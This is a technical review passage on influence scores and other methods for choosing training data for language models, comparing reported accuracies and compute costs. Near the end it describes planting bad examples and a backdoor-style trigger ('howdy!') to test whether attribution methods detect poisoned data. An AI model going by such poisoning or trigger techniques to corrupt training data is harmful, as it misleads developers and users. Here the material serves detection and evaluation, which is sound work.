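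Influence functions and EK-FAC did far worse than random choice. One reason may be that the whole training set is a bad reference set for them. If training has reached a minimum, the average gradient over the training set is zero, and so is every example's score. In practice, training stops a little earlier, so the scores depend on whatever gradient is left. If the scores were pure noise, they would have done as well as random choice, so they must have led to systematically bad selections, perhaps because unusual images have large gradients.

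Tan and colleagues got larger gains on CC12M, a collection of 12 million captioned images from the internet. They trained CLIP models on parts of it and measured how often each model matched an image to the right class name without further training. A model trained on all the pairs matched 37.2% of images correctly. CLIP score is a common filter that keeps the pairs whose captions best fit their images according to an existing CLIP model.

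| Method | 10% kept | 20% kept | 40% kept | 60% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 19.7% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 29.0% |
| CLIP score | 24.1% | 27.4% | 32.4% | 34.1% |
| Influence functions | 22.3% | 24.8% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| Diff-In | 25.8% | 28.3% | 33.5% | 36.2% |

Even ordinary influence functions beat random choice on image-caption pairs from the internet. The captions often have little to do with the images, so a method can gain a lot just by avoiding mismatched pairs, as Data Shapley gained when many labels were wrong. The CLIP score detects them directly and accounts for most of the improvement. Diff-In adds another 1 to 2 points.

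## Do influence scores choose better data for language models?

In most comparisons, selecting pretraining text with influence scores has worked better than selecting it at random, but the gains are small, and a simple classifier for educational text has done about as well. In fine-tuning, selecting examples by comparing the model's internal representations of them has matched or beaten gradient-based scores, some of which did worse than random selection.

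### DsDm

Engstrom, Feldmann and Madry (2024) introduced the approach for pretraining in *DsDm*, which uses datamodels, the regressions that predict a model's loss from the examples it trained on. Datamodels turn the search for the best subset into sorting. The predicted loss on a reference example $r$ after training on the subset $S$ is

$$\hat L_r(S)=b_r+\sum_{i\in S}c_i(r),$$

where $c_i(r)$ is the effect of including text $i$. After averaging the coefficients over the reference set, the best subset of $k$ texts consists of the $k$ with the lowest averages. For example, a web page that lowers the loss on one reference question by 0.03 and raises it on another by 0.01 has an average of −0.01. It ranks ahead of a page that lowers both losses by 0.005.

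Engstrom and colleagues estimated the coefficients with TRAK on small models and then trained larger ones on the selected text. These larger models performed about as well as models trained with twice the computation on data chosen by earlier methods. They also found that choosing text because it resembles sources people consider high quality could be no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse.

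DsDm assumes that the effects of individual texts add up, which is false for copies of the same text. It also computes the scores only once, so they can't reflect changes in which texts help the model as it trains.

### Predicting influence with a small model

MATES, which Yu, Das and Xiong introduced in 2024, updates the scores as training goes on:

1. Train the main model on random text for a while.
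2. Take a sample of new texts. For each one, let a copy of the model take a single training step on it, and record how much the loss on the reference set falls.
3. Train a small language model of the BERT type to predict this number from the text alone.
4. Use the small model to score the remaining texts, and continue training the main model on those with high scores.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the updated main model.

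The reference set is usually LAMBADA, a collection of passages from novels in which readers can guess the last word only if they read the whole passage.

Hao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *BLISS*, criticise MATES for judging each text by a single step. Their method trains two small models together. A score model gives each text a score $h_i$. A proxy model, which stands in for the large one, trains on the texts with the weights $P_i=e^{h_i}/\sum_j e^{h_j}$. The score model then adjusts its scores to lower the proxy's loss on the reference set, $L_{\text{ref}}$. The derivative it uses is

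$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{ref}}}{\partial h_i}=-P_i\Bigl(s_i-\sum_jP_js_j\Bigr),\qquad s_i=\nabla L_{\text{ref}}^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i).$$

Here $s_i$ is the ordinary influence score, computed in the proxy. A text's score goes up if its influence is above the weighted average. If three texts have equal weights and influences of 4, 1 and −2, the average is 1, so the first score rises, the second stays the same and the third falls. The proxy has only 31 or 160 million parameters in the main experiments, which makes the inverse Hessian much easier to handle. An extra term in the loss keeps the proxy's predictions close to the large model's. Removing this term lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points.

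Hao and colleagues trained Pythia models on 25 billion tokens of web text in five rounds. The first round used random text, and each later round used the 20% of text with the highest scores. The table gives the average accuracy on nine tests, mostly of reasoning and general knowledge. SemDeDup removes texts with nearly the same meaning, and QuRating learns quality ratings from a larger language model. The figures for most of the earlier methods come from the MATES paper.

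| Method | 410 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5% | 46.4% |
| DsDm | 44.9% | 46.7% |
| QuRating | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| SemDeDup | 45.2% | 47.1% |
| MATES | 45.7% | 47.5% |
| BLISS | 45.9% | 47.9% |

BLISS leads MATES by 0.2 and 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. Each test result is uncertain by 0.5 to 2.1 points because the number of questions is limited. If these errors are independent, the average is uncertain by about 0.45 points, not counting variation between training runs. The lead of about 1.5 points over random choice is harder to attribute to chance.

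Hao and colleagues also used the text chosen for the 1-billion model to train one with 2.8 billion parameters. After 15 billion tokens, the BLISS model reached 49.0% and the MATES model 47.6%. But the two already differed after the first round, when both had trained only on random text, and this time BLISS was 0.7 points behind. There is no random baseline for the later rounds.

Predicting influence from the text alone seems to be harder for code. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (Xing, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed the MATES recipe with a 1.1-billion-parameter code model and 100 billion tokens. The selected code was not significantly better training data than random code. The small model's predictions had a rank correlation of at most 0.16 with the measured influence, and using 80,000 measured examples instead of 20,000 hardly helped.

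The measured scores were more useful. Xing and colleagues took 20,000 code samples, measured the one-step influence of each, and continued training on either the better or the worse half. The better half gave better results on most of seven programming tests. They didn't test a random half, so the difference may come partly from harmful code in the worse half.

### Choosing text at every step

Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *OPUS*, skip the prediction and score candidate texts at each training step. Their score for a text $z$ is

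$$U(z)=\eta\,(P\nabla L(z))^\top g-\eta^2\,(P\nabla L(z))^\top G,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $P$ describes how the optimiser rescales the gradient, $g$ is the average gradient of a few reference texts, and $G$ is the sum of the rescaled gradients already chosen for this step. The first term is the one-step estimate from TracIn, corrected for the optimiser. The second lowers the score of texts that push the model the same way as those already chosen. OPUS then draws texts at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores, because $g$ comes from a small batch and is noisy.

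Wang and colleagues trained two sizes of GPT-2 on 30 billion tokens from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. The optimiser was either AdamW or the newer Muon, which treats each weight matrix as a whole. GREATS also selects at every step but uses the raw gradients. The table gives the average accuracy on ten tests.

| Model and optimiser | Random | GREATS | Educational classifier | OPUS | Random, 60 billion tokens |
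|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 774 million parameters, AdamW | 39.3% | 39.7% | 40.2% | 41.4% | 39.6% |
| 774 million, Muon | 39.7% | 39.4% | 39.9% | 40.3% | 40.1% |
| 1.5 billion, AdamW | 40.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% | 41.0% | 41.3% |
| 1.5 billion, Muon | 40.3% | 39.2% | 40.7% | 41.8% | 41.3% |

With 30 billion training tokens, OPUS had the best result in all four settings, while GREATS did worse than random selection in three of them. This suggests that accounting for the optimiser matters, although OPUS also differs from GREATS in other ways.

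The largest model's gain with Muon depends heavily on one test, WSC, in which a model chooses which of two answers correctly resolves a pronoun. Guessing gives 50%. The model trained on random text got 36.5%, as did many of the others, however their data was chosen. OPUS got 48.1%, which is still worse than guessing but adds 1.15 points to its average. On the other nine tests, its lead over random choice is only 0.3 points.

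The results on FineWeb-Edu, which contains only text that a classifier rated as educational, are stronger. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 45.0% when trained on text that OPUS selected from the lower-rated part of this collection, and 41.8% when trained on random text from the same part. Without WSC, OPUS still leads by 1.5 points. Wang and colleagues also used OPUS to select scientific text for further training of Qwen3-8B, an existing model with 8 billion parameters. They report that half a billion selected tokens gave better results than the full 3 billion.

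### The classifier in DATE-LM

These methods are hard to compare across papers because the papers use different data and different ways of keeping the selection diverse. DATE-LM, the benchmark from the tests with unsafe data, removes some of these differences. Jiao and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on FineWeb and saved it after 10,000 and 30,000 steps. Starting from each saved model, they scored a million new texts, chose 100,000 of them and trained for another 200 steps. They used LAMBADA as the reference set. The table gives the total compute for scoring and training, relative to training on random text.

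| Method | Accuracy from 10,000 steps | Accuracy from 30,000 steps | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.7% | 49.8% | 1 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 47.5% | 50.3% | 1 |
| Representation similarity | 47.5% | 50.2% | 4.3 |
| Gradient similarity | 47.6% | 50.3% | 11 |
| MATES | 47.8% | 50.1% | 1.13 |
| Educational classifier | 47.7% | 50.6% | 1.07 |

In the runs from 30,000 steps, changing the random seed moved the average by at most 0.1 points. All the gains over random text are larger than that, and so is the classifier's lead over gradient similarity, but the differences between keyword search, representations and gradients are too small to matter. If seeds have a similar effect at 10,000 steps, the classifier's 0.17-point lead over gradient similarity there is only just larger than seed variation, and its difference from MATES is negligible.

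There are two reasons for caution besides seed variation. BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions, accounts for 0.7 of the classifier's 1.0-point gain at 10,000 steps and 0.5 of gradient similarity's 0.8. Jiao and colleagues also added random noise to the scores to make the selection more diverse, and reported each method's best result from several noise levels. With too much or too little noise, the attribution methods could do worse than random choice.

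Better estimates of one-step influence would probably not have closed the gap with the classifier. Jiao and colleagues also selected texts by the measured effect of one training step, which MATES estimates. This selection scored 50.4% from 30,000 steps, below the classifier's 50.6%.

But the design may put influence methods at a disadvantage. The 200 steps cover about 0.2 billion tokens, while the model had already seen about 10 billion after 10,000 steps. Jiao and colleagues expect methods that adapt to the model to gain more over a long run. In Wang and colleagues' longer runs, OPUS beat the educational classifier in all four FineWeb settings.

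The classifier and the influence scores don't necessarily favour the same text. Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o rate code samples for educational value, and the ratings hardly distinguished high-influence samples from low-influence ones. They didn't train models on the top-rated code, so the result doesn't show which ranking is better.

### Useful text changes during training

Methods that adapt their data selection during training make sense only if the value of a text changes as the model learns. Xing and colleagues measured the influence of the same 20,000 code samples at five points in training. The rank correlation between the scores at 20 billion and 40 billion tokens was 0.56, but between 20 billion and 100 billion it was 0.26. The ranking became more stable later, with a correlation of 0.69 between 80 billion and 100 billion. Clearly harmful samples stayed harmful more consistently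 than helpful samples stayed helpful. One could therefore remove the worst code early and leave the finer choices for later.

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, studied such changes without a reference set. They credit each training step with how much closer it brings the parameters to those of the finished model, $\theta_T$:

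$$\lVert\theta_T-\theta_t\rVert^2-\lVert\theta_T-\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2.$$

They then divide this among the texts in the batch. Suppose the four-number model starts with a prediction of 0 and ends at 5. A first step on the 11 moves the prediction to 1.1, which reduces the squared distance from 25 to 15.2, so the 11 gets a credit of 9.8. The 11 would get the same credit even if it were a typing error that had pulled the finished model away from the right answer.

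Nishida and colleagues applied this measure to 18 Pythia training runs, with models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. Literary text scored as more useful early in training, and text about science and technology scored as more useful later. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, hard-to-predict text contributed most in the middle of training, which doesn't fit a simple progression from easy to difficult text.

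They didn't train any models on selected text, so we don't know how much a schedule based on these findings would help. Developers of some recent models already use more mathematics and code in the later stages of training. The measure partly supports this practice, but a text can move the parameters towards their final values without improving the model's abilities.

### LESS

For fine-tuning, a developer often has one target in mind, such as answering exam questions, which makes it easier to choose a reference set. LESS, by Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), selects instructions and responses for such a target:

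1. Fine-tune the model briefly on a small random sample with LoRA and save several checkpoints.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient for every training example and convert it into the update that the Adam optimiser would make. Compress the result with a random projection.
3. Compute and compress the gradients for a few examples of the target task.
4. Score each training example by how closely its update points in the direction of the target gradients.
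5. Fine-tune a new model on the examples with the highest scores, such as the top 5%.

The score adds up the cosines over the checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate:

$$s(z,r)=\sum_t\eta_t\cos\bigl(\nabla L(r,\theta_t),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_t)\bigr),$$

where $\Gamma(z,\theta_t)$ is the Adam update for the training example.

LESS uses only the direction of each gradient because the magnitude depends strongly on the length of the response. The loss on a response is an average over its tokens, and the gradients of different tokens partly cancel out. If the token gradients pointed in random directions, their average over 1,000 tokens would be a tenth as large as their average over 10. Ranking by dot product would therefore tend to put short responses at the top, whether or not they help with the target task.

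In the original tests, training on the 5% of examples that LESS selected often gave better results than training on all of the roughly 270,000 examples. LESS also beat a method based on the similarity of representations.

### Representations instead of gradients

DATE-LM's fine-tuning track did not reproduce that last result. For each of three targets, Jiao and colleagues chose 10,000 of 200,000 examples from the Tulu 3 collection and fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on them. The targets were MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), GSM8K (school maths) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks).

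| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, range of three runs | 59.4–60.9% | 59.1–60.1% | 65.3–66.3% | 1 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 59.5% | 60.2% | 62.5% | 1 |
| Representation of the last token | 61.2% | 59.2% | 65.9% | 6 |
| RDS+ | 62.4% | 59.6% | 66.9% | 6 |
| Gradient similarity | 58.4% | 57.8% | 65.5% | 11 |
| LESS | 60.0% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 11 |

The random runs differ from each other by 1.0 to 1.5 points, which means that many of the differences between methods mean little. RDS+ beat all three random runs on MMLU and BBH. LESS was no better than random choice on MMLU and GSM8K, and worse than every random run on BBH. This version of LESS may have been less accurate because it used one checkpoint to save computing time, while the original used several.

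RDS+ comes from Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. It represents a text by a weighted average of the model's last-layer activations, with more weight on later tokens:

$$e=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}i\,h_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{m}i},$$

where $h_i$ is the activation at token $i$ and $m$ is the number of tokens. With four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later activations get more weight because the model has read more of the text by then. A training example's score is the cosine between its average and that of a reference example. How one combines the activations evidently matters, since RDS+ did better than the last token alone on all three targets.

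Ivison and colleagues also tested much larger pools, selecting up to 2.5 million examples from up to 5.8 million. Many recent methods did worse than random selection in these tests, and some got worse as the pool grew. RDS+ did better than the more complicated methods in every setting.

A larger pool may fail to help because it contains more examples with misleadingly high scores, even though one can always ignore the additional examples. Suppose one example in 1,000 is useless but ranks near the top because of some quirk in its gradient. A selection of 10,000 would include 200 of these if the pool held 200,000 examples, and could include 5,800 if it held 5.8 million.

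RDS+ selects training examples only by their resemblance to the target task, without estimating influence. This may be enough for ordinary instructions. If the target is a maths exam, similar maths problems are an obvious choice, and a gradient-based score is worth computing only if it leads to a better selection.

### Selection for reinforcement learning

Similarity to the target may be less useful in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts at a problem. A program checks each answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. With common training methods, the model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or always fails, however closely that problem resembles the target.

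Gradients can be used to estimate how each problem would affect the current model, but computing them requires the model to attempt every candidate problem again after each update. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (October 2025) avoids most of these attempts by reusing earlier ones. The method compresses the gradients, selects the most influential problems, trains on them for a while, then selects again.

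With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, this took 2.66 times fewer training steps than using the full dataset, and each stage used only 10% of the problems. The step count leaves out the computation needed to collect the attempts and score the problems. The old attempts also become less representative as the model improves, which makes the estimates less reliable.

### How far ahead to look

MATES and OPUS estimate how a text affects the model after one training step, although developers care about the model at the end of training. In theory, following the effect for more steps should be better. SGD-influence follows it to the end of training, but one can also stop after any number of steps.

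The choice of how many steps ahead to measure influence can reverse a ranking. Suppose text A lowers the reference loss by 3 units along a high-curvature direction, where each later step halves the effect. Text B lowers it by 1 unit along a flat direction, where each later step removes only 1% of the effect. After one step, A's effect is three times as large as B's. After 20 more steps, A's effect has almost vanished, while 82% of B's remains.

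Deng and colleagues found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that scoring examples by looking a few training steps ahead often works as well as or better than scoring them over the whole run. This fits their finding that estimates with the AdamW correction become less accurate as more steps follow. Looking further ahead measures something closer to what the developer wants, but the larger errors may outweigh that benefit. Looking only a few steps ahead also requires less information about future batches, which a developer choosing data during training doesn't have yet.

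### What counts as good data

All of these scores except Nishida and colleagues' depend on the reference set. If a developer chooses LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last words of passages from novels, "good data" means text that helps with that task. The same text may not help with other tasks, such as writing database queries.

Hao and colleagues compared four reference sets using a 410-million-parameter model and 10 billion tokens. LAMBADA gave the best average accuracy, 44.7%, which was 1.15 points above random text. Broadening the reference set to include the other three, which contain questions about science, everyday physics and Wikipedia articles, lowered accuracy to 44.1%.

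Influence scores for different coding tasks can conflict. In Xing and colleagues' experiments, the scores for writing short functions in Python, Java and C++ had rank correlations above 0.5 with each other. But all three had negative correlations, from −0.11 to −0.38, with the scores for DS-1000, a set of data science problems, even though those problems are also in Python. A developer who averages the two kinds of scores has to decide how much weight to give each ability.

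The domain of the reference set also affects how ordinary text is ranked. When Nishida and colleagues used scientific text as the reference set for a TracIn-style score, scientific training text was strongly overrepresented among the highest-scoring examples early in training. When the reference set was literature or hobbies, text about science and technology was overrepresented among the lowest-scoring examples. These scores didn't consistently show the shift from literature to science that appeared when the finished model was the target.

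A reference set can also be fitted too closely to the final tests. Wang and colleagues built theirs by searching the pretraining data for documents similar to questions from their benchmarks. When they used an ordinary held-out sample of the pretraining data instead, their largest model's average accuracy fell from 41.8% to 41.0%. But WSC accounts for this difference as well. On the other nine tests, the ordinary sample did slightly better, at 41.4% compared with 41.0%. On six further tests that they hadn't used to build the reference set, OPUS averaged 40.1% and random text 38.1%, so at least some of the benefit carried over to other tasks.

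## When do influence scores repay their cost?

Selecting better data may raise a language model's accuracy by a point or two, but the computing power used for selection could instead have trained the model on more data. Selection is worthwhile only if it improves the model more than that extra training would.

### Scoring a pool and training on part of it

Training a model with $N$ parameters takes about $6N$ operations per token. The forward pass, which computes the model's output, takes $2N$, and the backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes $4N$. Computing a candidate's gradient requires both passes, so scoring a whole pool with the full model takes as much computation as training on it once.

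If training once on everything costs 1, scoring costs $s$ and the developer then trains on a share $f$ of the pool, the total is

$$s+f.$$

With $s=1$ and $f=0.3$, the total is 1.3, so scoring the pool and training on the selected data takes more compute than training on the whole pool. If a model a tenth the size does the scoring, the total falls to 0.4. The developer could use the same compute to train on a random 40% of the pool, so the selected 30% has to produce a better model than a random 40% would. Comparisons between selected and random sets of equal size don't account for the compute used in scoring.

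If $k$ training runs use the same scores, the compute per run falls to $s/k+f$. With $s=1$ and $f=0.3$, this is 0.8 for two runs and 0.4 for ten. Scoring is also more worthwhile when a run makes several passes over the selected data. Four passes over 30% of the pool take 2.2 including the scoring, compared with 4 for four passes over the whole pool. But computing gradients at four checkpoints, as the original version of LESS does, raises $s$ to about 4.

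### What happens when the scoring counts

Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, fine-tuned more than 600 Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 2.5% to 100% of a pool of 96 million tokens. They also estimated how many operations each selection method needs compared with training a 7-billion-parameter model once on the pool. Keyword search needs almost none, comparing texts with a small embedding model needs about 1% as many as the training, ranking by perplexity needs about a third as many, and LESS needs about 1.8 times as many.

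LESS gave the best results when only training compute was counted. When selection compute was counted too, keyword search and embeddings did better for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. LESS and perplexity came out ahead only for the 70-billion-parameter model, where a 7-billion-parameter model did the scoring. Curves fitted to the smaller models' results suggest that perplexity becomes worth using when the trained model is about 5 times as large as the scoring model, and gradient-based scores such as LESS when it is about 10 times as large. These ratios are rough, since they come from a few tasks and a single pass over the data.

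Yin and Rush also spread the compute for the gradients over several target tasks, since stored training gradients work with any reference set. With a 7-billion-parameter model and exam questions, LESS matched the lower-compute methods at 10 tasks and outperformed them at 20. With 13 billion parameters, it matched them at 5 tasks and outperformed them at 10. More reuse can't make LESS worthwhile where it does no better than random choice, as on two of the three targets in DATE-LM.

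### Storage and scale

Storing the gradients takes space. A billion documents with 4,096 compressed gradient values each, at two bytes per value, need

$$10^9\times4{,}096\times2\approx8.2\times10^{12}\text{ bytes},$$

or about 8.2 terabytes. Disks of that size are affordable, but a drive that reads 5 gigabytes per second needs 27 minutes to go through the data for each new batch of reference examples. In one test by *LoRIF*, loading gradients took up 96% of the scoring time with LoGra.

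Stronger compression makes the scores less accurate. The table gives results for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and 233,000 training texts. The times cover scoring all the training texts against 487 reference texts and exclude the initial preparation.

| Method | Storage | Time | Linear datamodelling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, gradients computed again | 2.3 GB | 20 hours | 0.39 |
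| LoRIF, large | 549 GB | 4.8 minutes | 0.34 |
| LoGra | 617 GB | 3.5 minutes | 0.31 |
| LoRIF, medium | 18 GB | 26 seconds | 0.21 |
| LoRIF, small | 4.4 GB | 3 seconds | 0.14 |
| Gradient similarity | 617 GB | 3.5 minutes | 0.06 |

Even the small version of LoRIF stores 19 kilobytes per text, more than twice the 8 kilobytes in the calculation above. The large version would need about 2,400 terabytes for a billion texts. *Follow the Gradient*, a 2026 paper that builds on LoRIF, stores 64 numbers per layer for each document instead of 1,024.

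The largest model in these tests has 70 billion parameters. *LoRIF* scored 3.8 million of that model's fine-tuning examples, which took 200 hours on two high-end graphics processors and used 1.4 terabytes of storage. Each batch of 1,000 reference examples then took 14 minutes. The largest pretraining corpus is probably still the 365 million passages that Chang and colleagues scored for an 8-billion-parameter model.

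Checking the scores by retraining is much harder at this scale. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the check was a single extra training step on the highest-scoring examples. This raised the probability of the model's response about twice as much as a step on LoGra's choices did. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) timed its method on models with up to 7 billion parameters, but mostly limited its retraining checks to models with up to 160 million because of the compute required. *STRIDE* (2026) reports linear datamodelling scores for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 18 billion tokens. Its scoring took 9.9 hours for the largest model, while LoGra and AirRep were too slow to finish.

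### Smaller models, old gradients and forward passes

The simplest way to save time is to compute the scores with a smaller model from the same family. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead compresses the target model, then briefly trains the compressed model to match the original's gradients and outputs. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, this cut the time from about 90 minutes to between 43 and 51, including the compression. A ready-made model with 1 billion parameters took 40 minutes.

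Data chosen with the full model gave an average accuracy of 49.1% on three tests. Data chosen with the compressed models gave 47.5% to 49.0%, depending on model size, so the smallest was hardly better than the ready-made model, at 47.4%. The comparison doesn't include randomly chosen data, so it doesn't show whether any of the scoring was worthwhile.

Reusing old gradients saves time when a developer selects data repeatedly during training. Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, stored gradients at one checkpoint and compared them with fresh reference gradients 40 steps later. The resulting ranking had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the ranking from a full recalculation, but its top 10% missed 10% to 22% of the examples that the full recalculation placed there. Recomputing gradients for only the top-ranked 30% recovered the same top 10% as the full recalculation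 in all seven settings. Each later selection then took 20 minutes instead of 67. The first selection still needs every gradient, so the whole process is 1.5 times faster over two selections and 2.3 times faster over five.

Selecting by score alone still worked worse than selecting at random. From a pool with equal numbers of maths problems and general instructions, it yielded only maths problems, and the model solved 26% of the test problems, compared with 39% after random selection. When Su and colleagues selected equally from both sources and from different prompt lengths, accuracy rose to 55% with all gradients recomputed and 51% with reuse.

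Other methods avoid the backward pass. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ZOIF*, first estimate the direction $\Delta$ in which the parameters should move to help with the reference set. They then score each candidate by how its loss changes after a small step $\alpha$ in that direction:

$$\frac{L(z,\theta+\alpha\Delta)-L(z,\theta)}{\alpha}.$$

This takes two forward passes, or $4N$ operations per token instead of $6N$. It mainly saves memory, because a backward pass has to store the outputs of intermediate layers. For a 7-billion-parameter model and 200,000 examples, the last step took 40 hours instead of 43. But finding $\Delta$ took longer than with gradients, so the total time was about the same.

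With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the best version of ZOIF averaged 52.0% on three tests, compared with 51.7% for LESS and 49.7% for random selection. The gain over random selection came from one reading test. On exam questions, ZOIF scored 1.2 points lower than random selection and 3 points lower than no fine-tuning.

Influence scores need only a single forward pass if they use only the output layer's gradient. That gradient is a product of the last activation and the error in the predicted probabilities, and the forward pass provides both. *For-Value* (2025) and RISE, the method in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, use this shortcut. With the full model, the shortcut reduces $s$ to about a third.

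In a data-selection test, RISE used a 32-billion-parameter model to choose 5,000 of 50,000 texts for training a 1-billion-parameter model. About 88% of the chosen texts came from the clean part of the pool, compared with 64% for keyword search. But the scoring took roughly five times as many operations as the 20 training passes over the chosen texts, assuming all the texts are about equally long.

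### Cheaper ways to rank the same data

The same calculation applies to the alternatives. In the table, the model to be trained has 7 billion parameters, and a value of 1 again means the compute needed to train it once on the whole pool.

| Method | Model that reads the text | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | None | About 0 |
| Classifier | 100 million parameters | 0.005 |
| Gradients from a small model | 700 million | 0.1 |
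| Probe in the middle layer | First half of the 7-billion model | 0.17 |
| Gradients from the full model | 7 billion | 1 |
| Language-model judge | 70 billion | 3.3 |

The judge's figure leaves out its instructions and written answers, so a judge can cost more than influence scores, as it did in Goodfire's experiment. However, its ratings don't depend on the model being trained, so they can be reused for later models. Another option is to train a classifier on the judge's ratings of a small sample. In DATE-LM, a classifier did well with little compute.

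Keyword search is hard to beat when the relevant documents contain distinctive words. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that TRAK found fell from about 90% to under 10%, and the share that EK-FAC found fell from 70% to 45%. Keyword search did well throughout because the functions had unique names.

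More computing power wouldn't necessarily have fixed this. If the model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor $1-p$, so a fact the model has learned with 99% confidence leaves only a hundredth of the gradient. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test, plain gradient similarity found 1% of the misleading documents without these changes and 100% with them, with almost no extra computation.

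### A pilot before relying on the scores

Someone who is considering influence scores can test them on a sample first:

1. **Plant known bad data.** Add a small, realistic share of bad examples to the sample, such as 500 among 100,000. Some should be paraphrases of each other, and some should share few words with the reference set. Also add harmless examples that look similar, such as refusals.
2. **Train one model and rank the examples.** Compare influence scores with random order, keyword search and a classifier, probe or judge. Count how many planted examples each method finds among as many examples as somebody could actually check.
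3. **Remove and retrain.** Remove the same number of examples with each method that did well, and the same number at random. Also train one model on the whole sample and one without the planted examples. If removing exactly the planted examples doesn't help, a better ranking of them won't either.
4. **Repeat with several seeds.** Test every model on questions that played no part in the scoring.

Keeping the share of planted examples small avoids the weakness of the control in the OLMo study, where half the data was bad. The planted examples also shouldn't have an obvious marker. A test of RISE used the planted trigger "howdy!" and counted every document containing that word as correct. RISE found more of these documents than keyword search did when both used whole model responses as the query, but searching for the word itself would have found them all.

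The number of seeds depends on how much the results vary. When Su and colleagues retrained models on identical selections, accuracy on maths problems varied with a standard deviation of 4.25 points. The difference between two averages over $n$ runs each then has a standard error of

$$4.25\sqrt{2/n}.$$

Each method needs about 6 runs for a difference of 5 points to be twice the standard error, and about 36 runs for a difference of 2 points. Results on other tasks vary much less between runs, so it makes sense to retrain the baseline a few times before planning the remaining runs.

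These runs add to the compute that selection takes. Suppose the sample is a tenth of the pool and the pilot compares six versions of the data with six seeds each. The 36 runs take 3.6 times as much compute as training once on everything, or 0.36 times as much if the pilot's model is a tenth the size. The earlier example, with $s=0.1$ and $f=0.3$, saved 0.6 of a full training run, so even the smaller pilot would use up more than half of that saving. A pilot makes more sense if the developer will select data many times, but a small model's results may not carry over to the large one.

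Influence scores can save reading time for somebody looking for harmful examples. If the first 1,000 examples ranked by influence contain as many harmful ones as the first 3,000 from a keyword search, a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each example saves about 17 hours. One can compare the value of those hours directly with the cost of computing the scores.
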